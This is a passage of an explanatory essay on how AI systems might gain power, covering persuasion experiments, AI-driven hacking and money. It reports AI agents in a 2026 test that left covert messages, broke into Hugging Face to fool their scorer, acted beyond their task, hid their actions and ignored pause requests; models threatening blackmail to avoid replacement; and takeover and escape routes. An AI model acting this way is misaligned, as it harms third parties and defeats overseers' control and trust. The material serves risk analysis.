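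Researchers have since tested how well real AI systems persuade people, in studies with tens of thousands of participants. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the change lasted at least two months. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase.

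The largest political study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points on average towards the model's position. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

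Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive versions also made more false ones. Information about the participant added less than one point. That finding seems to conflict with *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal details such as the participant's age and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

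That estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 1 up to 2.6 to 1. The *Science* experiments had more than 80 times as many participants and tried three ways of personalising the argument, so the small effect they found deserves more weight. An AI with personal data on everyone may gain less from it than people fear, at least in open argument. Neither study tested whether an AI could use someone's secrets to threaten them.

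In 2026 researchers turned to whether AI could persuade people better than experts could. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

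The AI's advantage seems to have come from how quickly and how much it wrote. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. This is some evidence against the idea behind the AI-box games, that a clever enough speaker can find the special words that will persuade a particular person. The experiments seem to have measured something closer to the ability to keep producing new arguments instantly.

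Two more experiments from 2026 tested abilities that matter for a takeover, getting people to act and persuading them covertly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

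| Experiment | Participants | Contact with the AI | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | 76,977 | About 9 minutes | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | One debate | GPT-4 with personal details ahead in 64.4% of unequal pairs | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | 6,923 | About 14 minutes | 4.6 points more than elite debaters | AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
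| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | About 7 minutes | Signing up by 12.8 and 19.7 points in two studies | – |
| Kalla, stealth | 3,160 | Eight weeks, or one open conversation | 1 point from stealth, 21 from the open conversation | – |

Kalla's figures are for a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 100-point scale. Three of the five rows also come from overlapping teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute and its academic partners, who used British participants throughout.

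### From percentage points to votes

The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters less, by a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?*

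Suppose that five million people vote in an election, and candidate A beats candidate B by 2,525,000 votes to 2,475,000. The gap is 50,000, but each person who switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so 25,001 switches would change the result. If 3.9% of A's supporters switched after one conversation, the AI would need

25,001 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 641,000 conversations,

or about a quarter of A's supporters. That is a large campaign, but a program that can hold many conversations at once could handle it.

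The weak point is treating a 3.9-point shift as 3.9% of votes. Someone whose preference for A falls from 90 to 86 will still vote for A. The shift could switch many votes or hardly any, depending on how many undecided people there are near the middle of the scale.

The AI would need more conversations if their effect faded before election day. If 40% of the effect lasted, roughly the share that remained after a month in the *Science* experiments, it would need 1.6 million conversations. If only 15% lasted, as in the longer follow-up of the contest with the debaters, it would need more than four million, but A has only about 2.5 million supporters. The AI would have to hold the conversations in the last few weeks before the election or talk to the same people repeatedly.

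B's opponents can use chatbots too, and they can warn people or correct false claims. Even a short lesson may help, judging by the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

The largest omission is the difficulty of getting people's attention, because the researchers paid participants to talk. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, 25,001 votes would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million instead of $2.5 million. That saving would help a campaign, but it would hardly give an AI control of elections.

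An AI assistant that people already use has their attention, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. In Kalla's stealth experiment, the best test of this case, the effect was about one point. A shift that small could still decide an election. If all of A's supporters used the same slanted assistant, and a one-point shift in their views became a one-point shift in their votes, 25,250 of them would switch, just enough to change the result. This would require near-total control of which assistant one side's voters use, and an election that was already very close.

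So far, results outside the laboratory look more like Kalla's than the debaters'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli quotes this prediction and accepts that AI now out-argues experts in experiments, but sees no sign of comparable effects in real life. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate AI-assisted operation that used a fake think tank and a made-up index of national sovereignty, but appears to have reached relatively few people.

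This absence is only moderate evidence. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American political campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages. A successful covert campaign might also never be discovered.

### From opinions to actions

A takeover scenario usually needs people to do things, and the petition experiments show that getting people to act is a separate problem from changing their opinions. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their real names and email addresses. Conversations with AI made many more of them sign, but the models and strategies that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Instructions to provide information about the issue were the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures.

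Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed opinions mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. The AI was good at getting sympathetic people to take an easy step, but turning opponents into activists would be much harder.

In one part of the contest with the canvassers, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus they had received to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

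These sacrifices are tiny compared with those in the scenarios. An engineer who helps an AI escape risks their career and perhaps prison, and someone who knowingly helps it build a weapon may be risking everyone's life. No experiment has come close to testing whether an AI could persuade people to take such risks, and no ethics committee would allow one that did. A shift of 10 or 20 points on a survey is almost no evidence of how many people would do such things.

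Deception gets around part of the problem, because a person can act against their own interests without knowing it, as Yudkowsky's helper does. Simon makes a similar distinction between persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect, and manipulation, which avoids inspection by deceiving them. Worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of false claims in a conversation and participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

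Ordinary fraud is probably better evidence than any of these studies. Human swindlers already persuade strangers to hand over their savings and carry suspicious parcels, and an AI could try the same tricks on many more people. There is less evidence on blackmail. In office simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair to stop him from replacing them. The executive was fictional, so the simulations didn't measure how often a real person would give in.

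### How few helpers would be enough

Defenders of the scenarios can reply that the average effect of persuasion hardly matters. An AI trying to win an election has to persuade thousands of voters, but one that needs someone to open a parcel or type in a password can ignore everyone who refuses. If one person in 10,000 would help, an AI that messaged a million people would find about a hundred helpers.

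The reply is a good one, but it leaves out the people who raise the alarm. Suppose that one person in 1,000 reports the approach to somebody who can stop the AI, and that the AI contacts people one at a time. The chance that it finds a helper before the first such report is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%.

These rates are invented, but the formula shows that sending more messages doesn't improve the 9%, which isn't clear from the count of a hundred helpers. Only the ratio of helpers to informers matters, so the AI has to choose people better or make its requests look too ordinary for anyone to act on a report.

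An AI could easily get people to run errands just by asking. Scammers keep operating even though people often report their messages, and few people would report a polite request to collect a package, especially if it came with payment. Persuading someone to help the AI escape would be much harder. Few people can release a leading company's model, they understand the consequences, and one failed attempt could put all of them on guard. An AI might do better by focusing on a single lonely or resentful employee, which is closer to how spies recruit than to anything in the persuasion experiments.

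A helper must also stay loyal. If the effect of a conversation fades as it did in the follow-up studies, an AI will have to persuade a helper repeatedly during a job that lasts months. It can do this without tiring, but every conversation gives the helper another chance to reconsider and leaves another record for an investigator to find.

### Advisers that leaders trust

An AI adviser can influence a minister's decision by choosing which options to present, which risks to mention and which experts to quote. It doesn't have to argue the minister out of a belief, and the minister may never have held an opinion on the matter.

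Kalla's stealth chatbot is the closest test of this route, and its tiny effect counts against the idea that a slanted assistant can gradually change its user's views. But the participants already had views on the policy and weren't asking the chatbot to decide for them. An official who asks for advice on an unfamiliar subject is more exposed to this kind of influence. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

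Of the four kinds of persuasion, this one seems to depend least on eloquence and most on a record of being right. A government that has had good advice from an AI for two years has a sensible reason to trust it, and checking every recommendation would cancel much of the benefit. But leaders also have rival advisers, other AI systems and political enemies looking for mistakes. A misaligned adviser would have to get its bad advice past all of them, or give good advice until doing so no longer mattered.

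### What developers track

AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe danger. OpenAI made it a tracked category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI would have rated a model "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interests. No published experiment shows anything like that. Recent models had reached "medium", two levels below "critical", when OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.

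OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of dangers it was still researching. He accepted that many aspects of the problem need a society-wide response, but didn't think this excused the company. His objection has merit, because rules against political campaigning don't address a model that manipulates its own developers.

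Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

In May 2026 OpenAI again included harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, this time in a Frontier Governance Framework written to satisfy California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The document also covers cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of the company's own safety decisions.

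OpenAI is now changing that document too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) attributes the rewrite to a model that broke into another company's systems and to signs that an upcoming model might reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promises better monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention persuasion.

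## Cyberattack as a route to power

AI companies have good reason to worry more about hacking than about persuasion, because language models are best at software. In a 2026 essay, Amodei described models going from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Code is text, so a model can learn it from the enormous amount that programmers have put online, and can write it without hands or a laboratory. Computers can also check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can train a model on millions of test results without paying anyone to mark its work. A model learning to advise ministers gets no such quick feedback, and CBN's chemists had to run hundreds of experiments in a vacuum to find out how often one tool worked.

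Many hacking tasks can be checked the same way. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of hidden data, the flag, which proves that it got in.

Attempts also take little effort, and many can run at once. If each has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But an attacker can practise on its own copy of a program, where nobody sees the failures. An AI looking for human helpers can't practise unseen, since anyone it approaches might report it.

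### What hacking would give an AI

An AI that wants to escape its developer needs other computers to run on. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He imagines an AI that arranges to run on a cloud company's chips, either by paying for them or by hiding among paying customers' programs. Its developer could then no longer unplug it, and it could hack more hardware or look for money.

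John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this was "completely unrealistic" because the best models need massive data centres, and few places in the world could host them. He is right about large numbers of copies, but a single copy of a big model can run on a few well-equipped servers, which many companies and universities own. Data centres are so large mainly because they serve many users at once. An escaped AI could probably find somewhere to run, but it would struggle to run Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies unnoticed.

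Hacking can also provide secrets. Passwords and digital keys give access to more systems, private messages can be used for blackmail or reveal defenders' plans, and a rival laboratory's files might include its best model.

Breaking into one organisation can also give an attacker access to many others. In 2024 a cybersecurity company sent its customers a faulty software update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. That was an accident, but an attacker who controlled such a supplier could do similar damage on purpose.

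### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying operation. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. They targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

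The hackers got into only a small number of their targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also describes Claude exaggerating its findings and sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reported that Anthropic ended the campaign by banning the accounts and warning the affected organisations.

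People chose the targets and wanted the secrets, so the campaign is evidence of an AI's skill but little evidence of what an AI would do with that skill unprompted. The ban worked because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic could monitor. That protection has since weakened. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some hackers who ran into Claude's safeguards switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

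### Claude Mythos

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to the public, so on 7 April 2026 it gave the model to more than 40 partners for defensive work only, under a programme named Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not originally trained the model for security. Its skill at finding flaws seems to have come with its general skill at programming, which suggests that any company that makes its models better at programming will also make them better at hacking.

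Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers after the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary, and explained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that it was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

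The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview and found that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

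In a long attack, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, its chance of finishing would be *s*³², where *s* is its chance of completing a step. The model would need an *s* of about 96.3% to finish 30% of the time and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. Real models can retry a step, so the true figures differ, but the effect helps explain why such scores can jump from one model version to the next.

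In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* collected the evidence and the sceptics' replies. One reply was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. That makes Mythos less exceptional, but it also means restricting a single model gave defenders only a short head start.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service for installing software. Heavy use by the agents crashed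 that service, and OpenAI wiped the messages when it rebuilt the service in early July. Few people at OpenAI understood what the messages meant, and when testing resumed the agents found a new way to leave them.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

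Many of these agents had exercises impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the exercises, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

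The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one, and obtained some private data, passwords and keys. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no tampering with its public models and data. The company fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Many of the agents had stopped when their test runs ended on 12 July, but METR could not establish why.

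OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible for the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, agents had gained full administrator access to a group of computers on OpenAI's own research network. An internal alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the next day the company connected its agents to the break-in.

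METR's figures are estimates. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own network, and the account of that attack comes from OpenAI.

People disagree about how much the incident reveals about AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the isolation was extremely lax. Guerrero-Saade, the OpenAI adviser who called the extinction arguments science fiction, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives both men some support, because it found that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident. But one of the investigators,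 writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next. Hugging Face had not hired OpenAI to test it, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Misra is probably right that training produced this behaviour, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded some complex cheating. That is not very reassuring, because a company that accidentally trains an AI to cheat may not find out until the AI has cheated somewhere important.

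The agents also cooperated more than their instructions required. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group, and two different OpenAI models took part. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would side with one another, though both models came from one company and had similar goals. But some agents ignored requests to pause and got in the way of each other's work.

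### Amodei's warning

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in. He wrote that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, such agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a persistent botnet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

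A botnet is a group of hijacked computers controlled remotely. In his warning, Amodei assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent, faster pace and that someone will again lose control of misaligned agents. He describes what such agents could do but gives no probability that they will do it. The period he named runs from March to September 2027.

He didn't explain how the agents would do it. Sabin found security experts divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would only need to break into a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

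The 2024 outage makes it fairly easy to imagine a cyberattack that disrupts most of what people do online. Controlling every network would be far harder. Amodei's damage figure fits disruption better than control, and it falls short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which is about AIs seeking power before they gain it for good. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

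Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that a swarm of AIs is harder to supply with the resources it needs than an ordinary botnet. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's warning, describes four ordinary botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026. They had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers.

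Such devices can flood a website with traffic, but they can't do an AI's thinking. Suppose that a model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory and each camera has 128 megabytes to spare. One copy would have to be spread over

500,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 3,900 cameras,

which would need to exchange data over home internet connections for every word it produced. That would be uselessly slow, so the swarm's controllers would still need proper AI chips somewhere. Lee calls this a leash that defenders have never had on a botnet. If the agents use a commercial model, its owner can cut them off, and if they use an open-weight one, somebody has to pay for the computing. An AI could slip the leash by stealing the computing, but then it would have to stay hidden from the owners of some very expensive machines.

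Others questioned Amodei's motives. Trent (2026) argued in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that fear of disaster serves Anthropic as marketing and that slowing the frontier would protect its position. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed a slowdown. Both run companies that might gain from one. Possible self-interest is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the agents could do what Amodei fears.

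### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders have the same tools as attackers. Project Glasswing let software companies look for flaws before anyone else had a model as good. Hugging Face used AI to detect the July break-in and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis, because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone committing one, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers.

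*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues more broadly that people threatened by a powerful AI could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. The Hugging Face case supports this argument so far, since the defenders' AI worked. It also shows the argument's weak point, because the attacking agents were supposed to be working for OpenAI.

Attackers' use of AI has not made established defences obsolete either. Sabin concluded in September 2026 that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more skilful, but that defenders still understood the attackers' methods.

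Familiar methods still work against organisations that are slow to protect themselves. Schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to install security fixes that a company like Google installs quickly. Even a very good defence lets some attacks through when an attacker can easily make thousands of them. If defences stopped 99% of attacks, an AI that attacked 10,000 organisations would still get into about 100. The agents in July also used flaws that nobody had known about, so no organisation could have fixed them in advance, although better isolation would have limited the damage.

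Defenders can also disconnect a machine from the network or turn off its power, which is how OpenAI ended the July attack. But the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for more than a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own, although it could have stopped them at any point by ending a test. If an AI had hidden copies in several countries, people would have to find every copy, and the owners of some of the computers might be unwilling to help. Shutting down the whole internet would cut people off from their own hospitals, banks and food suppliers.

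### What the record supports

The evidence so far best supports the first of the five links, freedom from the AI's owners. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against its wishes and stayed active for days. They also worked on hiding what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the model directing them was still running on OpenAI's chips. A takeover would require the AI to stay free after its owner finds out, and no incident so far has come close to that.

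The evidence for the second link, resources, is weaker. The agents obtained passwords and access to other companies' servers, which an AI seeking power would also want, but they used them to try to pass a test. Nothing in OpenAI's or METR's account suggests that the agents earned money or set up copies of their model elsewhere.

The fourth link is defeating opposition. The agents escaped notice for a while, but ordinary security work then stopped them. They weren't trying to defeat anyone, so this is weak evidence about how an AI that was trying would fare. An attack on a power grid or a weapons system would be a more serious test, and it would involve physical equipment that the July agents never touched.

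Hacking has so far contributed nothing to the third link, hands, or the fifth, self-sufficiency. A stolen password can give an AI access to a factory's computer system, but someone or something in the factory still has to move the parts. Hacking could even set back an AI's self-sufficiency, because its own chips depend on the networks and power stations it could disable.

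## Money and economic dependence as a route to power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took passwords and data but did not try to make money. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to try, because it could use money to pay for chips to run on and to hire people for physical work.

Economic power could also pass to AI systems that never tried to gain it. Companies and governments might hand over one task after another because AI does the work more cheaply, until they could no longer function without it. This dependence could grow without an attack, and without the plan and budget an AI would need to buy its way to power.

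### Earning a living

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of whether an AI could support itself by honest work. The index consists of 240 projects that people had already completed, most for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the original. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60.

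In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Agents often handed in corrupted files or unfinished work, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name succeeded on 41.3% thirteen months later, more than twice the previous version's score.

If its successes were of average value, each project it attempted would bring in

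0.413 × $632.60 ≈ $261.

Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes. At that price, the agent would make a profit if it wrote fewer than about 6.5 million tokens per attempt, ignoring the smaller charge for what it reads. The estimate that it would earn an average of $261 per attempt may be too high, because the best agent of 2025 did better on lower-paying projects. That agent completed 2.5% of all the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value.

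Competition would also reduce the profit. Clients who can rent Claude from Anthropic have little reason to pay an unknown freelancer much more than the cost of the computing. An escaped AI would make a good profit only if it could do something that commercial AIs couldn't, or if it had stolen its computing power.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and work that involves dealing with clients or belonging to a team. The index therefore doesn't test whether an AI can find customers, open a bank account, sign a contract or collect an unpaid bill. An AI is not a legal person, so it would normally need a human or a company to hold the account and sign contracts on its behalf, and that partner could keep the money or call the police. Cryptocurrency solves part of this problem, since anyone who knows the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it.

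### The Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, human hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Binance said the hackers used a fake job interview and one of the company's internal AI tools (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*).

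The theft shows how much an attacker can steal online through hacking and deception, skills an AI might have. Keeping the money is harder. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators and cryptocurrency companies had frozen about $3 billion within days. The thieves moved the rest through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. A co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic thought they had used ordinary automation under human oversight rather than an AI agent.

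An AI could probably manage those transfers, but it might still need people to turn the money into something it could spend. A researcher who has followed North Korean hackers for years told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. An AI without North Korea's state backing or history as a regular customer would be in a weaker position if its launderers decided to keep everything.

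Suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion between 2021 and 2026, and Greig quotes a former FBI official who wrote that the country uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction. That makes North Korea more dangerous, but it hasn't brought the country anywhere near controlling the world.

### What the money would buy

The projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $22 for each hour of human work, or $44,000 for a 2,000-hour year. For computing, suppose that one copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second without stopping. In a year it would write about 1.6 billion tokens, which would cost

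1,577 million × $40 per million ≈ $63,000

at Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows what the Binance money would buy if the thief spent it all on one or the other. The last row assumes that launderers keep half of what the authorities didn't freeze, which is an invented figure.

| Money available | Workers for a year | AI copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $6.3 billion, the whole sum | 143,000 | 100,000 |
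| $3.3 billion, after the freeze | 75,000 | 52,000 |
| $1.65 billion, after the launderers' share | 38,000 | 26,000 |

An escaped AI could hardly buy its computing from Anthropic, which would be watching for it. It would have to rent or steal chips, which might cost less because Anthropic's price has to cover more than the hardware. At $63,000 a year each, 300 million copies would cost about $19 trillion a year, so even if that price is much too high, the AI would fall far short of the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's essay.

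A small conspiracy is much cheaper. An AI that employed 500 people for three years would spend about $66 million on wages, while the average reported loss from a North Korean cryptocurrency hack in 2026 was $185 million. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop a plot that needs a laboratory and a few hundred helpers who don't know what they are working on. It would seriously limit an AI that has to build an industry, because a single leading-edge chip factory would cost more than the Binance thieves had left.

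### Getting what people measure

An AI that gained power through people's economic dependence on it could use everyone else's factories and budgets. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gave an early account of how this might happen, starting from the difference between what people want and what they can easily measure. For example, police can count reported crimes more easily than crimes they have prevented, and an investor can see a portfolio's value on paper but may not know how much real control it brings.

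Machine learning works by trying many things and keeping what scores well, so it improves whatever people can measure. For a while this helps almost everyone, as companies make more money and people really do get richer. Later, an automated police force reduces reported crime by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Advisers persuade investors who want to change the world that they are doing so.

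People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complicated, they need AI to work out the corrections, and that AI also optimizes for something easy to measure. Christiano expects there may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong.

The second half of his essay adds AIs that want influence for themselves. Such an AI would do well in training as a way to gain influence, so developers would have trouble telling it from one that wanted to help. It would go on being useful until society could no longer recover from a widespread failure of its automated systems. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures that left these AIs in charge. Control could also pass without bloodshed, for example if an automated army ignored its generals' orders.

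In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process. He imagined humanity delegating its work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought influence. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that these institutions' dependence on human labour matters even more. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which workers spend on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have to keep some of the population on their side.

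AI would weaken these ties one at a time. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, giving employers even more reason to automate. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People in the early years would have good evidence that automation was making them better off.

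As wages shrank, governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers. They could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, with AI. Culture would also change, since AI systems would produce much of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want. AIs could keep spreading ideas that harm the people who follow them, which would otherwise tend to die out with those people.

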